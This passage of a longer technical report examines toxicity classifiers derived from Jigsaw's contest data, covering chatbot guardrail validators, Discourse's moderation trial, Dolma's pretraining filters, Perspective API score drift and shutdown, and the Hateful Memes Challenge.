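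Guardrails AI's pages are inconsistent about which model this is. The main page lists toxic-bert, Unitary's name for the "original" model from the 2018 contest, but a walkthrough, *Check whether an LLM-generated response contains toxic language*, lists the "unbiased" model. The walkthrough appears to be right, because all seven labels belong to the "unbiased" model. The "original" model has only six, and none is for sexually explicit content.

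The default threshold also differs between the pages. It is 0.5 on the main page and 0.25 in the walkthrough, so a sentence that scores 0.3 would pass under the first and fail under the second. Guardrails AI states that 0.5 worked best in its experiments, but doesn't describe on the page which texts it tested or how it defined "best". A threshold that works well on insulting forum posts could work badly on customer-service chats.

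NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for controlling chatbots, includes the validator in a built-in list of checks. The example settings in NVIDIA's *GuardrailsAI Integration* use sentence-by-sentence checking and a threshold of 0.5. A developer who copies those settings uses NVIDIA's toolkit to run a Guardrails AI validator, which relies on a Unitary classifier trained on Jigsaw's data.

In March 2026, Guardrails AI released a second validator that doesn't use Detoxify at all. It sends the text to a general-purpose language model, by default Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and has that model judge it. Almost everything a developer sees is unchanged:

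| | 2024 validator | 2026 validator |
|---|---|---|
| What judges the text | Classifier from Detoxify | General language model |
| Categories | Seven from the 2019 contest | The same seven |
| Default threshold | 0.5 (0.25 in the walkthrough) | 0.5 |
| Default unit | Sentence | Sentence |
| Where it runs | Developer's computer | By default, Anthropic's servers |

Detoxify could predict only the seven categories for which Jigsaw had collected labels. A general language model doesn't need these categories, because a developer could describe any rule in ordinary English, such as a ban on mocking customers' spelling. Guardrails AI presents the new validator as an alternative to the old one, so it probably kept the categories because existing users would know them and could switch easily.

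Unusual names such as "severe toxicity" point to Jigsaw, and Guardrails AI also says that the validator it is offering to replace is the Detoxify one. The threshold of 0.5 is much weaker evidence of Kaggle's influence because it is the obvious default for any score between 0 and 1.

Jigsaw's label names have survived better than its definitions. Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language LLM* (2026) omits Jigsaw's condition about people leaving a discussion and circularly defines "toxicity" as general toxic content and "severe toxicity" as extremely toxic content. The old classifier had at least learned what raters considered toxic from hundreds of thousands of their judgements. The new validator depends on how a particular language model interprets the words, which can change if a developer chooses another model. The page gives no accuracy figures, so a user can't tell which validator makes fewer mistakes.

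### What a score of 0.5 means

A threshold of 0.5 had a meaning in the 2019 contest, where a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said it was. If a classifier accurately predicts the share of raters who would object, blocking at 0.5 applies the majority's view.

Detoxify's scores may not accurately reflect the share of raters who would call a text toxic. Unitary's loss gave extra weight to comments about identity groups, which can shift the scores, and the contest metrics depend only on the order of the scores. Unitary's documentation reports no test of calibration and recommends no threshold. A score of 0.5 from a language model is even less closely tied to a share of raters. Guardrails AI describes that number as a confidence score without explaining how the model produces it, so a developer who keeps the same threshold after switching models may be setting a quite different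 standard.

The validator's rules also affect how strict a given threshold is. Suppose each label, on its own, wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences. Because a sentence fails if any of the seven labels exceeds the threshold, between 1% and 7% of harmless sentences will fail, depending on how much the errors overlap. Checking sentence by sentence adds to this. Even with an error rate of only 1% per sentence, a harmless answer of 20 sentences has a chance of

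1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of losing at least one of them, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, so the real figure is likely to be lower. But chatbot answers are often long, and a reader may not notice that a sentence in the middle has disappeared.

Some errors can't be fixed by changing the threshold. A tired student might type the complaint about "this stupid essay" to a chatbot, but it scored 99.7%. A developer would have to raise the threshold above 0.997 to let it through, and would then miss a lot of real abuse. Unitary also found that "Women are not as smart as men" scored 91.4%, so the model can detect some insults that contain no swear words. But a threshold high enough to accept the student's complaint would also accept the sexist claim.

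### Warnings and outputs left behind

Unitary warned about this weakness from the start. Its documentation says that swearing will probably make a comment score as toxic even if the writer is joking or self-deprecating, which could disadvantage vulnerable minorities. It recommends the library for research, further training on carefully chosen data, and helping moderators find harmful content faster. Unitary's launch article adds that the models are likely to behave unexpectedly on text unlike the contest data.

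None of these warnings appear on LLM Guard's toxicity pages or on Guardrails AI's page for the 2024 validator. LLM Guard's documentation does give the model's name, unbiased-toxic-roberta, in which "unbiased" refers to the contest on unintended bias. Unitary's staff wrote in Scientific American that all three models, including this one, were still likely to be biased, but a developer who knows only the name could easily think this one is not.

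Both packages also leave some of the model's outputs unused. Unitary trained it to predict nine identity labels along with the seven kinds of toxicity, so it can estimate whether a text mentions, for example, Muslims or gay people. Protect AI describes its scanner's result as toxic or non-toxic, and Guardrails AI's validator checks only the seven toxicity labels. The bias training still affects those scores, but the identity outputs would have given developers an easy way to check whether harmless prompts about one group are flagged more often than those about others. They could have logged the flagged prompts that mention each group and had someone read a sample. The 2026 validator has no identity categories.

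The largest change is in the text the models classify. Unitary trained its models on comments by people arguing on Wikipedia and news sites, while guardrails apply them to requests and machine-written answers. A chatbot asked to explain why a phrase is offensive may have to quote it. If the validator checks each sentence separately, it scores the quotation without the explanation, with even less context than Jigsaw's raters had.

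Chatbot users can also ask politely for something dangerous. OPEA repeats Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, but its example of a toxic prompt is a question about how to poison a neighbour's dog without being caught, which is not rude. OPEA's model flags the question, perhaps because Intel also trained it on chatbot prompts. Training only on the contest comments does little to teach a model that a polite question can be harmful, so a developer who relies on such a model needs another check for these requests.

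### A forum company tries Detoxify and drops it

The best public account of Detoxify in daily use comes from Discourse, which makes software for online forums. Discourse used the models for ordinary comment moderation, which is close to what they were trained for. Discourse (2023) introduced a module that scored every new post and could send those above a threshold to human moderators. Administrators could choose any of the three models and set a separate threshold for each kind of toxicity.

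Fedora, which develops a version of the Linux operating system, turned the module on for its forum. The administrator who announced it in *More AI is here* was a little sceptical, planned to set the thresholds to keep false alarms rare, and had the software only flag posts for a person to review. This is almost exactly how Unitary had recommended using the library.

Discourse eventually decided that the models were too strict for many of its customers. A staff member explained in a forum discussion that the models worked well for companies with no tolerance for toxicity on their own sites, but produced too many flags in more relaxed communities. The thresholds also confused people. In the same discussion, one administrator asked whether a higher threshold was stricter or more lenient (it is more lenient).

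A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, so the complaint was partly about settings. But it wouldn't have made the classifier accept friendly swearing in one community and reject mild sarcasm in another. Discourse has since removed the module, citing poor performance, confusing thresholds and a lack of customisation. Administrators now write their own instructions for a general language model. Guardrails AI also switched to a language model but kept the contest's categories, whereas Discourse let each community replace them.

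Before the change, Discourse staff tested the guard models Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on the dataset from the original Jigsaw contest and reported that both did very well. This is a reasonable way to check that a new model can do the old one's job, but it can't show whether the new model solves the problem of relaxed communities, because the labels record one general standard of toxicity rather than each community's own.

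### What download counts can show

The documentation of the toxicity checks in LLM Guard and Guardrails AI contains no comparable account from a named user. Download counts show wide interest in LLM Guard but are weak evidence that people use this particular scanner. In mid-2026, pepy.tech's *llm-guard* listed about 2.98 million total downloads, including 269,747 in the previous 30 days. About 95% of the last quarter's downloads were of versions released after the switch to Unitary's model.

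These figures include downloads by automated systems that fetch the package again each time they test software, so one company could account for thousands of downloads. They also include downloads by people who never use the toxicity scanner. In Ben's experience, most teams run only a few scanners, usually for personal data, passwords and prompt attacks, and sometimes for toxicity.

The model's download count supports this. The LLM Guard package is only 137 kilobytes, too small to contain the classifier, which has to be downloaded separately. At about the same time, Hugging Face counted 74,822 monthly downloads of unbiased-toxic-roberta from all sources, including LLM Guard. That is just over a quarter of the package's monthly figure, so most package downloads probably didn't lead to a new download of the model. The comparison is rough because a computer can reuse a stored copy, and Protect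 AI's faster ONNX version is counted separately.

Even an active scanner may not block anything. Guardrails AI's validators have a setting for what to do when a text fails, and the default is "noop" (no operation). Developers have to choose a different setting to remove toxic text or raise an error.

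## Contest data in pretraining filters and the Perspective API

The packages that load Detoxify check text while somebody is using a chatbot. Jigsaw's labels have also influenced language models earlier, when developers choose training text. Sometimes the link is direct, as in Dolma, a large text collection cleaned with classifiers trained on contest comments. Other developers cleaned their text with Perspective, Jigsaw's free scoring service, which is closely related to the contests but predates them all.

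### Dolma's "hate" and "NSFW" classifiers

The Allen Institute for AI built the Dolma dataset so that researchers could study the data used to train language models. It contains about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of English, mostly from web pages. To filter out abusive text, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (*Dolma*, 2024) trained two classifiers on the comments from the 2018 contest. They used fastText, which classifies a text by averaging numerical representations of its words and applying a linear rule to the average. It largely ignores word order but is fast enough to process billions of pages.

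Each classifier makes one yes-or-no distinction, so the team had to regroup the contest's six labels:

| Classifier | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Hate" | Comments with any label other than "obscene" | Comments with no label, or only "obscene" |
| "NSFW" (not safe for work) | All comments labelled "obscene" | All other comments |

The classifiers' names are misleading. The "hate" classifier learned from every comment that raters had called toxic, so its examples of hate include rude remarks about someone's editing. Judging by the contest's label counts, at most about a tenth of these comments also had the identity-hate label. The "NSFW" classifier learned from swearing in Wikipedia arguments. Soldaini and colleagues note that it detects toxic text on sexual or obscene subjects, not sexual content in general.

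The classifiers score each sentence on a web page separately, and the Dolma team's software deletes only the sentences that score above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the team trained small language models (1.2 billion parameters) on differently filtered text. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the content, and one of 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%. The stricter filter generally produced better models, but the team chose 0.4 because the lower threshold would have left too little text to reach the target corpus size. A threshold somewhat above or below 0.4 would have made little difference, since most scores were close to 0 or 1.

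"Better" here means better at general tasks such as answering science questions and choosing the likely end of a story. None of these tests measured whether the models wrote less abuse, which was the filter's purpose. The 2026 audit *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, reports that a study by Longpre and colleagues found toxicity filtering reduced unsafe output but somewhat lowered benchmark performance. The two results may both be right, because the classifiers and the text were different. The audit still treats Dolma's classifier as a current filter.

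Soldaini and colleagues also checked for bias against varieties of English. They ran the classifier on Reddit forums devoted to particular places, and the share of comments it marked as toxic differed by less than five percentage points between any two places. They concluded that there was little or no bias, which is generous because a gap of four points would be large for a filter that removes only about 6% of web text. The check compared countries, so it also could not detect bias against a dialect within one country, such as African American English.

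### Which later models inherited the filter

The Allen Institute trained its first OLMo models on the Dolma corpus, and researchers still use them. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) had two OLMo models, both trained on Dolma 1.7, label hate speech. It found that the corpus already contained 55.6%, 60.0% and 33.7% of the test texts from three well-known hate speech datasets, counting a text as contained if all of it or any 13 consecutive words appeared there.

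One likely reason so much hate speech got past Dolma's hate filter is that the team ran its toxicity classifiers on web pages and Reddit posts but not on the code it took from GitHub, where researchers often publish their datasets. Soldaini and colleagues found that many other benchmarks had entered Dolma through its code.

Researchers can also inherit the filter without giving it much attention. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) compares several ways of cleaning a corpus and uses Dolma as its "no-filter" baseline. According to its appendix, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments had already removed toxic text from Dolma. All the methods compared therefore started from text that had lost some sentences because of crowd workers' votes from 2017 or earlier.

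The institute seems to have mostly stopped using the filter for its newer models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the sources for OLMo 2, which took academic papers, mathematics and Wikipedia from Dolma 1.7 but its web pages from another corpus, DCLM-Baseline. DCLM-Baseline also used fastText, but to select high-quality pages. A mention of fastText in a recipe is therefore not evidence of a link to Jigsaw. Neither is the name Dolma, since *Olmo 3* (2025) introduces a new collection, Dolma 3, whose web filtering mostly follows DCLM's.

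Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) may have reused Dolma's classifiers in *The Common Pile v0.1*, a collection of openly licensed text. They extracted web text with a pipeline similar to Dolma's and filtered for toxicity with a separate threshold for each source. Luca Soldaini worked on both projects. Reusing the classifiers would have been natural, but the similar pipeline doesn't prove that they did.

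Two other projects from 2025 used different labels altogether. *Common Corpus* (2025) has its own classifier, Celadon, trained on 600,000 passages from ToxicCommons, a dataset of public-domain texts. Celadon had to handle nine languages, old-fashioned vocabulary and scanning errors, so English Wikipedia comments would have been poor training data. It also uses different categories, scoring violence and abuse as well as bias about race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and disability, but not insults or obscenity.

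*Apertus* (2025), a family of multilingual language models, also used labels from the ToxicCommons project. Its developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. Only the order of the scores matters under this rule, as in a contest scored by ROC AUC, so the developers don't have to choose a score threshold. But the rule removes the same share of documents in every language, regardless of how many are abusive. If 1% of the documents in a language are abusive, at least four-fifths of those removed are not.

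Although the training data has changed, these filters are still small because larger models take much longer to run. Celadon takes five minutes to check 100,000 passages, while a language model with eight billion parameters takes 3.4 hours. At those rates, a single machine would need about four months to check Dolma's 3.7 billion web documents with Celadon and over 14 years with the language model.

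### Perspective came before the contests

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, building on its study of personal attacks with the Wikimedia Foundation. It published the data for its first contest that December, and the contest ended in March 2018, so the original service cannot have come from the contests.

After that, the contests and Perspective influenced each other. The first two contests addressed shortcomings of Perspective, which later offered six main scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. These match the six labels of the 2018 contest, with "obscene" renamed "profanity" and "identity hate" renamed "identity attack". Jigsaw may have developed both lists together, so the match doesn't show that the categories originated in the contest.

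There is also no sign that Jigsaw deployed a winning entry. According to Jigsaw, the later multilingual version of the Perspective API used Charformer, a model described in the team's own research. *Bye Bye Perspective API* reports that the service eventually covered 18 languages and that Jigsaw trained it on 38 million records. Even if Jigsaw used every comment from its first two contests, they would make up only about 6% of those records.

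Perspective was free and usually responded in about a tenth of a second. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media used it to manage comments. Researchers could send it raw text and get back a score between 0 and 1. Once many researchers had used it, others had a further reason to do the same, because they could compare their results with earlier ones.

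### What researchers used it for

In the same paper, Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They sorted them by main use:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline, tested against labelled data or other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Critiques of Perspective itself | 18 |

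Researchers could discover Perspective's mistakes in the 83 baseline papers because they were testing it. In the 140 papers on evaluation, online discussion and filtering, they used it as a measuring tool, so its mistakes became part of their results.

The review found these papers through three scholarly databases. The first author classified them by hand, mostly from the passages around each mention of Perspective, and a language model classified them again as a check. The two classifications matched 97.2% of the time on whether to include a paper but only 80.3% of the time on its type of use, so the total number of papers is more reliable than the breakdown by type of use. The researchers rechecked the disagreements and changed three labels.

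The figure of 29 for filtering training data probably needs the most caution. The researchers describe this use as removing toxic text from the data for language models. Yet in the list of datasets that accompanies the review, this category includes *Conversations Gone Awry* (a 2018 collection of Wikipedia discussions that turned hostile) and a set of offensive comments in Austrian German. Neither is a corpus for pretraining a language model, so probably fewer than 29 papers filtered a pretraining corpus.

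But a count of papers is a poor measure of how many people a filter affects. Soldaini and colleagues reviewed developers' disclosures about several large models and found that Google had used Perspective to identify toxic text for PaLM 2, a major commercial model in 2023. Google didn't give the threshold or say whether it scored sentences or whole documents. OpenAI used word lists and its own classifiers for GPT-4, while Meta appears not to have filtered Llama 2's training text for toxicity.

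In the review, the researchers excluded 168 papers after reading them because the papers didn't use Perspective. Most of these, at least 85, had used datasets from Jigsaw's Kaggle contests, even though the search wasn't designed to find them.

### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores using a test set in which half the comments were toxic, and real text is rarely like that. Suppose a score of s means that a comment has a probability s of being toxic in such a balanced set. If the share of toxic comments is really π, the probability becomes

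sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

Some researchers treated text as toxic if it scored at least 0.7. A comment scoring exactly 0.7 has a 21% chance of being toxic if 10% of the collection is toxic, and a 2.3% chance if 1% is. Real comments won't match these figures exactly, but a filter with this cutoff may delete much more harmless text than readers would expect from a score of 0.7.

Long documents raise another problem. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. The limit hardly matters for short comments, but a developer who submitted whole web pages would have received scores based only on the opening of each page.

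### When one tool both filters and grades

The most serious problem Hartmann and colleagues describe arises when developers use Perspective to filter a model's training text and evaluators then use it to test the finished model.

1. A developer has 1,000 documents, of which 100 are abusive. The classifier catches the 70 that contain open insults but misses 30 that express contempt politely. It also wrongly flags 45 harmless documents, many of them in a dialect it handles badly.
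2. The developer deletes the 115 flagged documents. Of the 885 that remain, 30 are abusive, or 3.4%, but the classifier considers all of them harmless.
3. The model learns from what remains. It sees polite contempt, but little harmless writing in the dialect.
4. An evaluator asks the model to write something and scores the results with the same classifier. If the model's writing resembles its training text, the classifier finds no abuse, while careful readers would object to 3.4% of it.

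The missing dialect doesn't affect the result either, because the test measures abuse in what the model writes, not how well it understands people. The model therefore gets an excellent score despite both kinds of mistake. A different classifier with different weaknesses, or human readers, might have found the polite contempt.

Researchers have found that Perspective makes the mistakes in this example. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it too often gives high scores to African American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, and it systematically misses hatred that takes background knowledge to recognize. Developers at Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to filter training data.

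Evaluators can produce the same effect without a pretraining filter. Some researchers used Perspective's scores as labels to train systems that steer language models away from toxic text, then used Perspective to measure whether the steering worked. A system can do well on such a test by learning to avoid text that Perspective scores as toxic, whether or not people would find it toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how large these effects are. Real models don't simply copy their training text, and can combine harmless sentences into an insult that the classifier recognises. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time, so the version that graded a model might not share every error of the version that filtered its data. The argument shows that a good score is weak evidence when Perspective both filtered the data and graded the model, but it doesn't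 show how misleading any particular score was.

A partial remedy is to test for what the filter might have removed. While building Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues tracked how well their models predicted tweets in African American English and in white-aligned English. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, compared the Dolma filters' scores for slang terms with how well a model trained on Dolma 1.7 predicted text containing them. The model's predictions were significantly related to the scores from a quality filter but not to the toxicity scores. The toxicity filter may therefore have harmed the model's handling of this slang less than critics would expect, at least in a model with one billion parameters.

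### Identical text, different scores

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions or announcing every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used toxicity test. The test uses about 100,000 sentences from the web, each cut in two. A language model receives the first half as a prompt and writes its own ending. Perspective then scores the result, and text that scores above 0.5 counts as toxic.

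The original scores dated from 2020 or earlier. When Pozzobon and colleagues submitted the same prompts in February 2023, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 had changed the other way. They report a net fall of 49% in prompts labelled toxic, but the totals in their table (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally chosen for scoring at least 0.75, only 5,228 still did.

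The lower scores may well have been more accurate, since Jigsaw was trying to reduce false alarms about identity groups. Pozzobon and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the text, so their study doesn't establish whether they were. It does show that old and new scores are not comparable.

This matters most when researchers rank models. HELM, a large public benchmark, had tested 37 language models over about six months and kept each model's score from the time of its test. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023. The share of outputs counted as toxic, HELM's main toxicity measure, changed for 13 models. The rank changed for 24, at least 11 of which moved only because other models' scores had changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place when its measured share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models stayed near the top, but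 many of the others had nearly equal scores, as in the Kaggle contests.

Researchers often made the problem worse by mixing old and new scores. They used the new version to score only the models' endings and kept the published scores for the prompts, which determine whether a prompt belongs to the toxic group. The toxic group therefore included thousands of prompts that the new version scored as mild, and mild prompts tend to lead to mild endings. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the models looked more toxic, especially on the toxic prompts.

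A downloaded classifier such as Dolma's doesn't have this problem, because the same file always gives the same text the same score. But it won't learn new slang or lose an old bias unless somebody retrains it.

### Closure at the end of 2026

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the shutdown to more capable AI and "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". Jigsaw also wants to work on other problems. It stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and is not helping users move to another service.

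The closure makes the problem of changing scores permanent, because nobody will be able to rescore old and new outputs with the same version. To preserve some scores, Hartmann and colleagues submitted 77 public datasets to Perspective between May and August 2026 and published the results for 5.9 million texts. About a third of these are comments from Civil Comments, the source of the 2019 contest data. The archive identifies each text without reproducing it, so users have to get the wording from the original dataset. Its scores come only from the mid-2026 service, not from earlier versions.

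The obvious replacements for Perspective share some of its weaknesses. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's labels and covers fewer languages than Perspective did. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, but it has a fixed list of 13 categories, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name.

Other companies' tools may be no better than Perspective, and could be worse. Jigsaw published training data, model descriptions and its own bias tests, so the service was unusually well documented and critics had a lot to examine. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the amount of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect. They cite a 2025 study in which Perspective detected hate speech on Twitter very poorly but still did better than the academic models. They recommend using human labels for new evaluations where possible and keeping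 the archive for comparisons with older results.

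## The Hateful Memes Challenge

Classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments often learned shortcuts, such as treating the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. In 2020, Facebook's AI group ran a contest with data designed to make another shortcut useless, that of judging a picture or its caption alone. Entrants had to estimate how likely each meme (a picture with a caption written on it) was to be hateful. An innocent caption and an innocent picture can be hateful in combination, so the goal, according to Facebook AI's *hateful memes challenge and data set*, was a system that considers the two together, as people do. DrivenData hosted the contest, which offered $100,000 in prizes.

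### How a benign confounder works

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture of a skunk with the caption "love the way you smell today", which is mean rather than hateful. A model that reads only captions will miss the insult. It might still score well on an ordinary collection of memes, because some words appear mostly in hateful ones. A model that receives both caption and picture can also rely on those words and ignore the picture.

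To prevent this, annotators took hateful memes and made "benign confounders" from them. A benign confounder is a copy in which they have replaced either the picture or the caption, changing as little as possible, so that the meme is no longer hateful. The skunk meme has one of each kind:

| Meme | Picture | Caption | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Skunk | "love the way you smell today" | Mean |
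| New picture | Roses | "love the way you smell today" | Harmless |
| New caption | Skunk | "skunks have a very particular smell" | Harmless |

A program that reads only captions must give the first two memes the same score. Suppose that a test set consists entirely of such trios. The hateful memes and the new-picture memes then have exactly the same captions, so the program can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Even if it ranks every hateful meme above every new-caption meme, its AUC is only

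½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75.

A program that looks only at pictures has the same limit.

Facebook's development set (for checking models during the contest) and first test set were less strict than this. In both, 40% of the memes were hateful only through the combination of picture and caption, and 10% were hateful in one part alone. Another 20% were harmless memes with a new picture, 20% were harmless memes with a new caption, and the last 10% were random harmless memes. A second test set decided the prizes. Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020), in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, count the memes in each:

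| Type of meme | First ("seen") test set | Final ("unseen") test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful through the combination | 400 | 729 |
| Hateful in one part alone | 100 | 0 |
| Benign confounders | 400 | 597 |
| Adversarial benign confounders | 0 | 674 |
| Random harmless | 100 | 0 |

A third of the final test set consisted of adversarial confounders, which were harmless memes that had fooled VisualBERT, one of Facebook's baseline models. The set also contained no memes whose captions were hateful by themselves, so looking for hateful captions would have helped a program less.

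### Making and labelling the memes

The annotators started from more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. Filtering reduced these to 162,000 distinct memes and then to about 46,000 candidates free of slurs, nudity and calls to violence. The annotators rebuilt memes using stock photographs from Getty Images because Facebook needed pictures it could legally share with researchers.

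Facebook gave its annotators much more guidance than Jigsaw had given its raters. Facebook's annotators had four hours of training, three practice rounds with feedback and a written definition of hate speech as an attack on people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. Attacks on famous people for other reasons did not count, nor did attacks on terrorist groups. Each finished meme took an average of 27 minutes of annotators' time, or about 4,500 hours for the first 10,000 memes. At that rate, Facebook could hardly have produced a dataset as large as Jigsaw's.

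The labels still contained mistakes. Agreement between annotators was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the forum thread *Question on Specific Image Classification*, entrants pointed out doubtful labels, and the organisers accepted that some were wrong. *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (Zhong, 2020) reports that about 10% of the training labels changed between the two phases of the contest.

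Kiela and colleagues' baseline results suggest that the confounders only partly achieved their purpose. On the first test set, the better of two picture-only models had an AUC of 0.577, and a caption-only model had 0.690. The best model that used both reached 0.754, only 0.064 higher than the caption-only model.

### AUC, accuracy and the comparison with people

More than 3,000 people entered the challenge. According to DrivenData's *Hateful Memes*, the top five entries had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84 on the final test set and accuracies of 70% to 75%. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (Velioglu and Rose, 2020), by the third-placed team, reports a slightly higher accuracy of 76.5%. People who labelled the first test set were 84.7% accurate.

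The winning AUC of 0.845 is not directly comparable with the human score of 84.7%, because AUC measures only ranking, while the human score is the share of memes that people labelled correctly. *Vilio* (Muennighoff, 2020), which describes the second-placed entry, compares both measures on the first test set. The entry's AUC was 0.825, practically the same as the 0.827 for people, but its accuracy was only 75.4%. Muennighoff attributes the gap to having optimised the models for ranking, whereas people are better at yes-or-no answers than at probabilities.

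A better threshold probably wouldn't have closed that gap. If the scores of hateful and harmless memes follow two bell curves of equal width, and half the memes are hateful, the best possible threshold gives an accuracy of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.825 gives 74.6%, close to what Muennighoff reports. To match people's 84.7%, a model would need an AUC of about 0.93. Real scores won't follow the curves exactly, but the calculation suggests that the top models were worse than people at separating the two kinds of meme.

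The two accuracy figures also come from different test sets. Half of the memes in the first set were hateful, so a program that flagged nothing would be 50% accurate. Only 36% of the final set was hateful, by Lippe and colleagues' count, so the same program would be 64% accurate. DrivenData's range of 70% to 75% is not impressive compared with that 64%. The 84.7% figure is also not the limit of human ability, since the people tested were trained annotators but not experts. Muennighoff reports the organisers' view that true human performance might be closer to 100%.

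### Ensembles, race tags and a rule

All five prize-winning entries combined several models. The winning entry, described in *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain* (Zhu, 2020), used four types of transformer that process pictures and text together. The table gives AUCs on the final test set except where marked.

| Place | Entrant | AUC | Models combined | Main additions |
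|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zhu | 0.845 | Four types | Tags for race, gender and web topics, plus a rule |
| 2 | Muennighoff | 0.825 (first test set) | 19 models of five types | Varied ways of extracting picture features |
| 3 | Velioglu and Rose | 0.811 | 27 versions of VisualBERT | 428 extra training memes |
| 4 | Lippe and colleagues | 0.805 | 15 versions of one model | Extra weight on some confounders |
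| 5 | Vlad Sandulescu | 0.79 | A simple ensemble | – |

Zhu thought that a few thousand memes were too few to teach a model about the people and events they referred to. He therefore used a Google service to find topics associated with each picture on the web, and a face classifier to estimate the race and gender of the people shown, and gave the results to the models as extra text. The extra text clearly helped two types of model, but made little difference to others or made them worse.

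Zhu also started one model from an earlier version that could judge whether a caption matched a picture, had it treat a match as harmless and a mismatch as hateful, and then trained it further on the memes. This raised the AUC on the development set from 0.765 to 0.778. Part of the gain may come from how annotators made the confounders. An annotator making the skunk meme harmless by changing its caption is likely to write a plain description of a skunk, so a matching caption would be a clue that the meme is a confounder. On a real website, though, plenty of harmless memes have captions that don't describe the picture.

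Fitzpatrick, in *Meet the winners of the Hateful Memes Challenge*, describes a final step that Zhu's paper omits. After averaging the models' predictions, the winner, whom Fitzpatrick calls Chu Po-Hsuan and Facebook calls Ron Zhu, applied a simple rule to detect racism, using the caption, the web topics and the race and skin tone of the people pictured. Neither account explains exactly what the rule did or how much it added to the score. Zhu reports that almost half of the hateful memes concerned race or ethnicity, so a rule for this one category could have helped noticeably.

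Such a rule could also wrongly flag harmless memes because of who appears in them. Jigsaw's 2019 contest would have penalised a model for such errors if they affected one of the nine groups in the contest's score. The memes contest scored each model with a single AUC across all memes, so a team could win even if its false alarms fell mostly on pictures of Black people.

The fourth-placed team's errors show how hard it was to get a model to use both a meme's picture and its caption. The team, Lippe and colleagues, found that their model did well when two memes had the same picture and different captions, but struggled when the captions were the same and the pictures differed. They concluded that it relied mainly on the text. Showing it the same-caption pairs three times as often during training, together with giving hateful memes extra weight, seemed to help. They also tried to make the network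 rely less on text, but this did not seem to help.

The model also lacked background knowledge. It failed to recognise Anne Frank, and it could not reason about groups such as wheelchair users or the Ku Klux Klan. The team tried adding labels from a program that identifies objects, but the labels did not improve the results. The program gave Black people and Muslims assorted labels such as "Nigerian" and "Ethiopian", and it missed guns and wheelchairs.

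### The pairs become a shortcut

The confounders also created a shortcut that Facebook had not blocked. If two memes in the test set share a caption, an annotator may well have made one from the other, in which case one is hateful and the other harmless. An entrant who notices this can use other memes in the test set as clues to a meme's label.

Zhong turned this into a method, using a program that grouped memes with the same picture and then grouped memes with the same caption. It matched pictures using a fingerprint of each image that changes little when the caption does. In a complete trio, one meme shares its picture with the second and its caption with the third. The program labelled that meme hateful and the other two harmless. It was about 98% accurate on the trios in the development set, without interpreting any of the pictures or captions.

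About 40% of the memes in the development and test sets belonged to such trios. Zhong labelled the test trios in this way and added them to the training data, which improved accuracy and AUC by over 10%. Roughly another 10% of the memes came in pairs. For each pair, Zhong used the models to pick the meme more likely to be hateful, then set its probability to 1 and the other's to 0. The final entry had an AUC of 0.923 and an accuracy of 86.8%, which was higher than human accuracy. Zhong acknowledges that the rules may not be practical in the real world.

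Entrants argued on DrivenData's forum about whether searching for repeated pictures or captions was allowed. VictorCallejas, in *Phase 2 Submissions Cheating?*, objected to scores of around 0.90 and thought the practice defeated the purpose of the contest. Another entrant replied that no rule prohibited it. A third described the pattern and argued that adjusting predictions afterwards is normal in most competitions. Several people in the discussion said that pseudo-labelling, however, was against the rules.

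DrivenData reviewed the leading entries and changed the leaderboard. Zhong's paper describes its method as the winning solution, but Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020) does not list Zhong among the five winners, probably because Zhong had trained on test memes with inferred labels. The papers by the top four teams do not describe comparing test memes with one another, and Lippe and colleagues state that they used pairs only in training. The omission is weak evidence that Zhu, the winner, made no such comparison, since Zhu's paper also leaves out the rule about racism.

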